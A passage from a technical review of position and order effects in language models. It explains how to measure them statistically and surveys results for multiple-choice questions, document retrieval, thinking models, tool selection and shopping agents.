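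Won and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside any such average, the proportion of items on which the model's majority letter is the same in both option orders. A model choosing at random would repeat its majority letter on 34% of items, because both sets of 20 answers have a majority 68% of the time and the two majorities match in half of those cases. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its letter on 9 of 18 dilemmas, which is not clearly above chance.

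The same mistake is easy to make with shopping agents. Llama-3.1-8B recommended the first product in about 97% of Buecheler and colleagues' trials, so its balanced average stayed near 50% whatever sales claim accompanied a product. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that advertising doesn't affect the model's choices.

A weaker position bias pulls the average part of the way towards 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between texts, and in the median run, order decided the choice for 40% of items. If a model prefers one kind of text in 80% of the remaining items, its balanced average is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%.

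Dropping the items where order decided the choice changes the sample. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much more support model judges give to answers from their own model family. The difference was 6.7 points across all pairs and 21.1 points across pairs judged the same way in both orders. The consistent pairs included many more from Qwen than from Gemma, so the larger figure comes from a different mix of judges and questions. It is useful as a check on the main result, but it isn't a corrected estimate.

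### Effects that cancel out

Order can affect an agent's choices even when it picks each position equally often. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* defines permutation sensitivity as the average difference between a model's answer probabilities under two orders of the same options. It defines positional bias as the distance between even shares and the model's average probability for each position. A model with no permutation sensitivity can't have positional bias, but the reverse doesn't hold. If an agent always takes the tool listed first of two in 50 tasks and always takes the one listed last in another 50, each position gets half the choices. The total variation distance from even shares is zero, but swapping the tools would change every choice, so the flip rate is 100%.

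*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a milder version of this in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Reversing the order of two items changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Being listed second raised a statement's probability by an average of 3.6 points in the first study, but the average effect in the second was only 0.3 points. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in 1.4% of them, so random variation accounts for few of the changes seen after reversing the order.

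Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how the two kinds of measure are related. In a balanced design, a task whose choice never changes adds the same number of choices to every position, so only the tasks that flip can make the shares uneven. The overall unevenness is therefore the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness within those tasks. They prove this for the standard deviation of the shares, and it holds for total variation distance for the same reason.

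For the agent in the opening example, the distance is 20% × 75% = 15%. Suppose a second agent changes its choice in 60 of the 100 tasks, and on those tasks it picks the first tool in half of the runs and spreads the other half evenly over the other positions. Its distance is 60% × 25%, which is also 15%, and both agents have a first-slot share of 40%. But the second agent's choices are completely stable in only 40 tasks, compared with 80 for the first. An evaluator needs the flip rate as well as the position shares to tell the two agents apart.

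Comparing accuracy before and after a random shuffle reveals even less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options changed small models' results on 25 to 30% of questions, with about as many gains as losses. A model that favours option D would produce the same balance, because a shuffle moves the correct answer to D about as often as away from it, so the balance is weak support for the paper's view that the changes were random. The paper also found that answers were spread about evenly over the letters, which is better evidence against a general position bias. Only repeated runs in the same order could show how much of the change was random.

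### Changes that reordering didn't cause

Many models give different answers to identical inputs, so an agent's choice can change between two orderings even when order has no effect. If an agent choosing between two tools picks tool A with probability *p* in either order, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5.

Noise of this kind can't push the disagreement between two runs above 50% when there are two options. An agent that ignores content and picks the first option with probability *q* reverses its choice when the options are swapped with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is above 50% unless *q* is exactly one half. Awuni and colleagues used this to interpret four families of judges. Gemma 2 reversed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs. Noise alone can't explain that rate, which fits a judge that picks the first answer 88% of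 the time. Yi 1.5 reversed 53.4%, but this is weak evidence of an order effect because its 1,164 pairs came from only 194 prompts. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were below 50%, where the reversal rate alone can't separate noise from a mild order effect. The 50% limit doesn't apply with four options, where random choice produces 75% disagreement.

The general solution is to measure repeat disagreement by running the same order twice. Ok and colleagues did this for three OpenAI models on MMLU, with one-letter answers:

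| Model | Two runs, same order | Two runs, different orders | Any change over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer detectably more often when the order changed than when it stayed the same. The last column exaggerates the order effect in all three models because four runs have more chances to differ than two. An agent choosing at random between two tools makes differing choices in 50% of pairs of runs and in 87.5% of sets of four. For the same reason, flip rates from studies with different numbers of orders aren't comparable.

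*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 200 sentences, with random sampling switched on. Each model rated the sentiment of each sentence on a numbered scale, then rated it again with the numbering reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave the same ratings on a repeat, but it changed 10.5% of them when the numbering was reversed. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 13.0% on a repeat and 14.5% with the reversed numbering, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of reversal exceeded the noise in six of the ten models.

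Wang and colleagues argue that noise hid the effect in the other four models, because reversing the numbers changed answers in all ten when they were set to always pick the most likely token. Their argument depends on a model at that setting always giving the same output for the same input, which isn't guaranteed for models that run on a provider's servers. Repeat runs are therefore worth including at that setting too.

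Subtracting repeat disagreement from the flip rate makes an order effect look small. Suppose an agent picks tool A in 60% of runs when A comes first and in 40% when it comes second. Two runs in the same order disagree 48% of the time, and two runs in different orders disagree 52% of the time, so the 20-point shift adds only 4 points of disagreement. For two options, the added disagreement is always the square of the shift, (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of choosing A in the two orders. GPT-6 Luna's excess of 4.2 points is roughly what a 20-point shift on every question would produce, or a complete reversal on about 4% of them. When choices are noisy, a moderate effect is easier to detect by comparing how often each item is chosen in each order than by using the flip rate.

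Noise also inflates the gap between the best and worst positions' accuracy, because the gap is calculated from the two most extreme results. Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 80% at every position, and the evaluator tests each position on a different set of 100 tasks. With four positions, the best will beat the worst by about 8 points on average, and with ten positions by about 12. Using the same tasks at every position reduces this inflation if repeated runs of the same task mostly agree. To estimate the gap from noise alone, the evaluator can shuffle the position labels among each task's results many times and recompute the gap each time.

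Total variation distance is also biased upward, because it ignores the sign of each deviation. A hundred random choices among four positions give an average distance of about 7% from uniform. The first-slot share doesn't have this bias, because the evaluator chose to measure that slot before seeing the results.

### Questions that are too easy

Order mostly changes choices that were already close. In tests of 41 open models, Ok and colleagues compared questions whose answers flipped with questions whose answers stayed the same. In about 85% of comparisons, the model's top two options had been closer in probability on the question whose answer flipped.

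High accuracy also limits the flip rate. If a question has one correct answer, every flip includes at least one wrong answer. Over *K* rotations, the flip rate therefore can't exceed *K*(1 − *A*), where *A* is the average accuracy. With four rotations and an accuracy of 98%, at most 8% of questions can flip. Across the 41 models, flip rates closely tracked accuracy, falling as it rose, so a lower flip rate may only mean that the test was easier for that model.

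The same ceiling limited Tamba's tests of GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 with inspect_permute, the permutation tool for Inspect. Tamba fixed the predictions by publishing a digital fingerprint of them before seeing half of the data. Position effects were detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors to show a pattern, and below it, the difficulty of the questions hid any effect of position. Within the range, Tamba found two patterns. In weaker models, accuracy fell steadily as the correct answer moved from A to D, and in models within a narrow band of ability, it dropped only at D.

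The limits of the band depend on the size of the test, since a test with more questions can detect smaller effects at higher accuracy. They also apply to questions with correct answers. A test of tool choice can avoid the ceiling by offering several tools that do the job about equally well. This makes a bias easier to detect, but it overstates how often order would change the agent's choice in a real list with one clearly better tool.

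### How many runs to make

Suppose an agent picks a tool in 50% of runs when the tool is listed second, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 60% when it is listed first. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of independent runs needed in each order is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

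Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes 385 runs per order, or 770 for two orders. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes 1,562 runs per order. With only 40 runs per order, the chance of detecting the 10-point rise is about 15%, so a non-significant result would be very weak evidence that order has no effect.

The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one task aren't independent. If a user's request mentions a feature that only one tool has, the agent will tend to pick that tool in every run. Running this task 385 times would give a precise result for that request and almost no information about others. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. If *ρ* is 0.3, ten runs of each of 40 tasks (400 in total) carry as much information as 108 independent runs.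 Adding new tasks therefore usually helps more than repeating the old ones.

Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, but with only six pairs of products in each of two categories. The price premium that offset one sales claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs of headphones. They therefore based their intervals on the pairs rather than the trials, and warned that with only six pairs, even these may be too narrow. Ovcharov likewise treated 1,600 answers as 400 questions because each question appeared in four versions.

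Using the same tasks in every order makes a test more sensitive, because differences between tasks cancel. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 200 tasks twice, once with tool A first and once with tool B first. The agent picks A both times in 79 tasks and B both times in another 79. In 30 tasks it picks whichever tool comes first, and in 12 it picks whichever comes second. So it picks A in 54.5% of runs when A comes first and in 45.5% when B does.

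If the evaluator treats these as two separate groups of 200 runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the 42 tasks in which the choice changed, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

With several runs of each task, resampling by task (the cluster bootstrap) does the same job:

1. For each task, compute the share of runs in which the agent picks A in each order, and subtract one from the other.
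2. Average these differences over all the tasks.
3. Draw a new set of 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each task together, and compute the average again.
4. Repeat the draw about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

For the results to apply to new kinds of task, the test has to include varied tasks, because resampling can't add variety that it lacks.

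### What to report

The example with 200 tasks could be reported as follows, assuming that the evaluator also ran each order a second time:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Orders run | A first and B first, on the same 200 tasks |
| Result in each order | A chosen in 54.5% of runs with A first, 45.5% with B first |
| Average over orders | A chosen in 50% |
| Flip rate | 21% |
| Repeat disagreement | 15% |
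| Difference between orders, with 95% interval | 9 points (3 to 15) |

The effect of order is visible in the results for each order but not in their average, which alone would make the agent look indifferent. Much of the flip rate could be noise, because the agent's choices also differ between repeated runs with the same order.

The interval matters most when a report finds no order effect. Wang and colleagues saw no disagreement in 200 repeats with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the 95% interval still extends to 1.9%. To claim that an effect is negligible, the evaluator should decide in advance how large an effect would matter and show that the interval excludes effects of that size. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* used a margin of 2 points in accuracy, and three of its models met it on every section of a 1,037-question set.

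The report should also name the model version, the reasoning setting and the software used to access it. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated its majority letter on 61% of Won and colleagues' dilemmas through a subscription command-line client, 39% through the developer interface and 22% with reasoning enabled.

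## Order effects in question answering

Two papers from 2023 found large order effects in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave the model a text and a list of labels, asked which label fitted, then shuffled the list and asked again. On TACRED, a test with 42 labels for the relationship between two names in a sentence, 87.9% of the answers changed, and the model favoured labels near the top of the list. On Banking77, which sorts customers' requests to a bank, only 35.7% changed, although its list of labels is longer. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to TACRED's difficulty, since models of that time were poor at extracting relationships from text. Prompting the model to reason step by step barely changed the bias.

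Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) described the U-shaped curve in the original *Lost in the Middle* paper. They put the answer to each question in one of 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages and moved that passage through the list. A search system supplied the other passages, choosing the most relevant ones that lacked the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the needed passage was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

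Similar tests of newer models usually find gaps of a few points. Larger gaps still occur in small models, in languages other than English, with certain prompts and on hard questions.

### Moving the correct option

The broadest recent test is *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, published in October 2026 by Yining Li and colleagues. Its eight models range from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and include OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model answered about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with the correct answer as option A, then B, C and D. The models ran without thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

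Li and colleagues used four prompts. In the first, they asked for the answer directly, and in the second, they did the same after five example questions with answers. The third added "Let's think step by step", and the fourth gave five examples with the reasoning written out. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
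|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With this many questions, chance would produce a gap of less than one point, so nearly all of these differences are real. Accuracy was usually highest when the correct answer came first. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B.

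Example questions can make the bias much worse. They more than tripled the gap for Qwen3-1.7B and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 points to 10.1, although they reduced it slightly for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples add their own bias if some letters are correct more often than others. Five correct answers can't be spread evenly over four letters, so an evaluator who uses five examples should also vary which letters are correct in them.

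Step-by-step prompting reduced the average gap across the eight models from 8.0 points to 3.5. It narrowed the gap for six models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's, which had been small. Adding five worked examples brought the gap below two points for five models but raised GPT-5.2's to 8.1, its largest in English.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less biased, but the table supports this mainly for the smallest model. When answering directly, Qwen3-8B had a smaller gap than both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4. Averaged over the four prompts, Qwen3-32B had the smallest gap, at 3.8 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.2.

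### The same questions in other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test on 1,425 questions in each of four other languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
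| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Chance could account for around two points here, because there are fewer questions. Most models did worse outside English, but their English results did not predict how. GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point gap in Chinese and no more than 6.0 in any other language. Qwen3-32B had a 29.5-point gap in Arabic and was steady in the other languages.

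Explaining isolated large jumps like these requires checking the raw answers. The test counts an answer as correct only if the option letter matches exactly, so a model would also lose points if it sometimes gave its answer in an unexpected form. Whatever the cause, a model's order effects in English are a poor guide to its order effects in Chinese or Arabic.

### Moving the needed document

For the document test, Li and colleagues gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and put that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions in each of four languages, again with thinking mode off. The gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst positions was 2.1 points in English and at most 2.7 in the other languages. The average gap across all eight models was 3.1 points in English and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. The largest gap was 9.8 points, for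 Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish.

Some of these gaps may be noise. A two-point gap is ten questions out of 500. If each position had different questions and the true accuracy were 70% at every position, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly five points. The positions here shared the same questions, so chance would produce a smaller gap.

The fall from over 20 points in 2023 to two or three now also overstates how much models have improved, because the newer test is easier. Li and colleagues drew the 19 other documents at random, so most are unrelated to the question and the model can find the right one by its subject. Liu and colleagues' model had to pick the right passage from a list of others that were closely related to the question but didn't answer it. Testing the new models on the old passages would give a fair comparison.

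Most models still had a U-shaped curve in the document test, whereas in multiple choice the first position was usually best. This may be because the model has to find the right document among 20, while four short options are easy to find and the difficulty is in choosing between them. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that position had much less effect on a model's reasoning once the model had retrieved the information it needed.

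The U-shape also depends on how much of the context window (the maximum amount of text the model can take in) the input fills. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* reports that the advantage of the beginning fades once the input fills more than about half of the window. Beyond that point, accuracy is higher the closer the information is to the end. Twenty short documents fill only a small part of a modern window, so Li and colleagues' results don't show what happens when an input nearly fills it.

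### Are thinking models immune?

Li and colleagues describe thinking models as "nearly immune to position bias". This is plausible, since reasoning written after the options can draw on all of them. But the study tested only two models in thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4's gap in English was already 1.5 points with step-by-step prompting, so there was little left to remove, and its accuracy in the multiple-choice test was lower with thinking on. The evidence for the claim therefore comes largely from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose accuracy became more even in both tests.

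Li and colleagues examined 65 questions about documents that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with thinking on. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had missed the most relevant one. The researchers couldn't explain the rest. The results suggest that thinking helps by making the model compare documents it would otherwise consider one at a time.

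Neither test was hard for a strong model. Tamba argues that when the best models show no bias on MMLU, this doesn't mean they are unbiased, only that the benchmark can't measure any bias they may have.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* tested more thinking models on harder questions, with similar results. Eight models answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, once with the five options in their original order and once with them shuffled. For the six stronger models, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. GPT-5 switched between right and wrong answers on five questions. QwQ-32B, the weakest of the six, switched on 64, or 6.2%.

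The same study separately sampled five answers to every question, which gives a rough measure of noise. GPT-5 gave five identical answers to 92.8% of the questions. When five answers aren't identical, at least four of the ten possible pairs differ, so two randomly chosen GPT-5 answers to the same question would disagree at least 2.9% of the time. Only 0.5% of its results changed after the shuffle, so the shuffle had no visible effect beyond ordinary variation.

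The test doesn't show that thinking was the reason. Turning thinking off reduced accuracy by 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, but the study didn't shuffle the options with thinking off. Five of the six stronger models scored above 97%, which again leaves little room for a position effect. The study also used a single shuffle, in which gains and losses can cancel.

### Harder judgments

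Order effects in thinking models are large on a harder task with one correct answer. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. A typical description is about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changes about 2% of the text. The model gets both versions and has to choose the sounder one. Each of the 1,858 pairs appears in both orders.

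Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. The difference comes from pairs that it got right in only one order, which make up 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of the total. In nearly half of the pairs, Opus 4.6 chose the version in the same position both times. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, and by the same calculation, its choice changed with the order in roughly 16 to 20%.

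Each model judged each order only once, so some of these changes are noise. Noise alone would affect both orders equally, but when models were right in only one order, it was more often the order with the sound version first.

These rates would be lower on an ordinary sample of pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders. Human reviewers also judged about 14% of the pairs invalid, and those may have no clear right answer. Still, the results show that when the difference between the options is hard to see, order can affect a strong model's answer even if it thinks first.

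The models were doing more than guessing in favour of the first version. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, another model checked its explanation and found that it had identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of cases. It could recognize the flaw but failed to act on it when the order changed. In one example, a model called the exclusion of failed runs a "red flag" in one order but praised it in the other for isolating the effect of interest. An evaluator who read only one such explanation couldn't tell that the verdict depended on the order.

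Moving the question itself can also lower the accuracy of thinking models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of a context of about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. When unanswered problems of the same kind filled the rest of the context, moving the target problem from the end to the middle lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 100% to 68% at the shortest length, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro's from 100% to 44%. Both models had thinking on. When the other problems came with worked solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost no more than four points at any length.

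In five older models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end, so the models had often solved the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from the other problems may explain this more than position does. Each result also rests on only 50 problems. At the shortest length, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models within four points of their usual accuracy for that position.

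### Can reasoning increase the bias?

Step-by-step reasoning can strengthen order effects on questions without a correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly position affected economic choices in four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, with and without such reasoning. With reasoning, the position coefficient rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, roughly tripled for Gemma 2, and roughly quadrupled for Ministral 3. For Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the preferred position switched. The paper suggests that reasoning can make a choice depend on what the model writes first, or justify a choice that position had already determined.

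This compares some reasoning with none, so it doesn't show that the bias keeps growing as the reasoning gets longer. *Tampered ML* measured how order affected the length of the reasoning. In pairs that the models judged correctly in both orders, the Claude Opus models wrote longer reasoning when the sound version came second, and they were often less confident. Longer reasoning can therefore accompany a harder order without causing the bias. To find out whether length affects the bias, an evaluator would have to run the same questions and orders at several levels of reasoning effort.

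The economic choices may also differ from exam questions in whether reasoning can settle them. Reasoning about a mathematics problem can uncover a fact that determines the answer, but there may be no such fact when two options are about equally attractive. Writing more then gives the model more opportunity to build a case for the option it started with.

### What size of effect to expect

For a large model answering English questions that it mostly gets right, moving the correct option or document should change accuracy by about zero to four points. With thinking on, the effect may be too small to separate from noise. Ok and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answers no more often after reordering than on a repeat, which suggests that this also holds for newer models on MMLU.

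A large model can still have a gap of 8 to 10 points if it answers directly or receives an unhelpful set of examples. Outside English, gaps above 10 points are common in smaller models and occasionally appear in large ones. For models below about 10 billion parameters, it is reasonable to expect a gap of 5 to 20 points even in English, and the worst prompt can produce far larger gaps.

Order effects depend more on how difficult the questions are than on which model answers them. Opus 5 is a strong thinking model, but order still changed its choice in about one in six of the *Tampered ML* pairs. Evaluators whose questions require close comparisons should expect results closer to these than to those on MMLU, and should run both orders even if the same model showed no order effect on an easier test.

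## Choosing from a list of tools or products

Several entries on a tool list or shop page may suit the task, and the agent often has to choose between nearly equal options. An exam question, by contrast, has one correct option, so order only matters when the model has trouble finding it. Experiments on tool and product lists differ in how closely matched the options are, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

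### Five tools for the same job

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose between tools that do the same thing. The researchers took real services from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers pay to use other companies' software, and sorted them into 10 groups of five by task, such as forecasting the weather or finding the coordinates of an address. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five tools could handle, and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. Each time, the model wrote a short chain of reasoning and then made at most one tool call.

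Blankenstein and colleagues scored each model by the total variation distance between its choices and an even split, once across the tools and once across the positions in the list. With five options, the maximum distance is 0.80, which a model reaches if it always chooses the same tool or the same position.

| Model | Distance from even shares, tools | Distance from even shares, positions |
|---|---|---|
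| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

The models favoured tools near the top of the list. If all the excess over an even split went to the first tool, Qwen3 would pick it 37% of the time and DeepSeek 70%, compared with 20% for a model without position bias. Each group had 500 runs, so chance alone would produce a total excess of only about 4 percentage points.

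In most groups, a model either chose one tool most of the time and showed little position bias, or had only a weak preference among the tools and showed strong position bias. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly dominates.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that picks the same tool in all five rotations also picks each position once, so a strong preference for a tool pushes the position shares towards 20%. A weak preference doesn't force the position shares to be unequal, because a model with no favourite could choose at random, and both distances would then be close to zero. The models instead choose by position when their preference is weak, which the arithmetic doesn't explain.

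Rotation also keeps the same tools next to each other, which can make one tool look better than the next. To check, Blankenstein and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 Turbo with the tools in random order. No tool's share changed by more than about ten percentage points, so most of the apparent preferences for tools are real, though ten points is still a lot when an even share is 20%.

### Is an even split what users want?

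*BiasBusters* defines bias as favouring a tool for reasons unrelated to its relevance or usefulness, but it measures bias as distance from an even split. The two are the same only if all five tools are equally good. The researchers matched the tools by function, but the tools could still differ in price, speed and reliability. If one weather service were faster and failed less often, the user would want the agent to choose it every time. An agent that did so would get 0.80 on the tool measure, the worst possible score.

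One of the paper's results suggests that the tools aren't fully interchangeable. When the researchers had a smaller model pick out the suitable tools and then drew one of them at random, one weather service still received few calls. They suspect that GPT-4.1 mini had trouble using it correctly even when it was the only tool on offer, which would be a sensible reason to avoid it.

The companies that sell these services have more reason to want an even split, since they earn money from each call. Blankenstein and colleagues are partly concerned with fairness to these companies. But a company with a better service could still reasonably expect more than a fifth of the calls.

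The position figures don't have this problem because rotation puts every tool in every position equally often. An agent that always chose the best tool, or always the cheapest, would choose each position 20% of the time. Uneven position shares therefore mean that something besides the tools affected the choice. Evaluators who care about users can rely on the table's position column but should be wary of its tool column.

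A position bias between equally good tools may not harm the user, because any of them would do the job. It becomes harmful when the tools differ in ways that the agent overlooks, or when a provider can reach the top of the list by paying or by manipulating the ranking.

### Fifteen tools with one right answer

When only one tool fits the request, position seems to matter much less. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, gave models a list of 15 tools with distinct jobs, such as checking the weather, setting an alarm and converting currency. They tested the original order, its reverse and three random orders. The instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B) called the right tool nearly 100% of the time at every position, though accuracy occasionally dipped when a tool with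 a longer name was last. Gemma 3 1B made more mistakes, but they were spread across the list.

This was a small side check in a study of how models represent tools internally. With two requests per tool and five orders, each position held the right tool in only ten trials per model. A model with a 25% error rate at one position would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The check can therefore rule out a collapse in accuracy in the middle of the list, but not a moderate drop.

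Wu and colleagues also measured how much the order of the list affected the models' internal states. In the three larger models, the identity of the needed tool accounted for 17 to 18% of the variation in these states, and its position in the list accounted for about 4%. The order therefore affected the models' internal states but hardly changed their choices, as would be expected if position only decides choices that are close.

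In a typical deployment, unlike in either experiment, some requests have one suitable tool and others have two or three that overlap. An agent might have one tool for sending email and another for sending messages, and a request to "let Anna know" could fit either. Before testing the effect of order, an evaluator should record how many of the listed tools could reasonably handle each request. The results should then be reported separately for each number of suitable tools, because a single average would depend heavily on how many ambiguous requests the test contained.

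### A shop with eight products

Products usually differ in function or price, so a shop can show how position competes with other reasons for choosing. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACES, a mock online shop with eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot with two rows of four products and has to put one in the cart. The user hasn't stated any requirements, so the prompt instructs the agent to choose something that would suit a typical person, after examining every product and explaining its reasoning.

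For each category, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page, randomizing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Better products were therefore no more likely to appear in the better slots, so if products in one slot were consistently chosen more often, the slot's position must be the reason.

They estimated that advantage with a conditional logit model. Each product's score is the sum of coefficients for its row and column, terms for its price, rating, reviews and badges, and a constant for any appeal these don't capture. A product's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its score.

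The bottom row and the fourth column are the reference, with coefficients of zero. GPT-4.1 has a coefficient of 1.045 for the top row and 1.122 for the first column. Its coefficients for the second and third columns, 0.019 and −0.013, are close to zero. If all eight products were identical, the terms for price, rating and so on would cancel, and position alone would set the probabilities:

1. The top-left product has a score of 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and the bottom-right product has a score of 0.
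2. The exponentials of these scores are 8.73 and 1.
3. The exponentials for all eight slots add up to 23.4.
4. The top-left slot gets 8.73 / 23.4 = 37% of the choices, and the bottom-right slot gets 1 / 23.4 = 4%.

With no position effect, each slot would get 12.5%. The same calculation for all three models gives these shares:

| Slot | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
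| Top row, column 1 | 37% | 11% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 12% | 27% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 12% | 23% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4% | 5% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. Moving a product from the top-left corner to the slot beside it would cut its share by two thirds with GPT-4.1 and more than double it with Claude Sonnet 4. So no single slot in a shop is best for all agents. Testing only whether an agent favours the first product would miss most of Claude's bias, because Claude picked the top-left slot about as often as chance would predict.

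The model assumes that each column has the same effect in both rows. If an agent particularly favored one corner, the model would spread that effect across the coefficients for the corner's row and column.

### Position against price, ratings and advertising

The same equation includes price, so the coefficients also show how large a price increase a better position can offset. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offsets roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4.1, moving it from the worst slot to the best offsets a price 3.8 times as high, although this estimate extrapolates far beyond the price changes that the researchers made.

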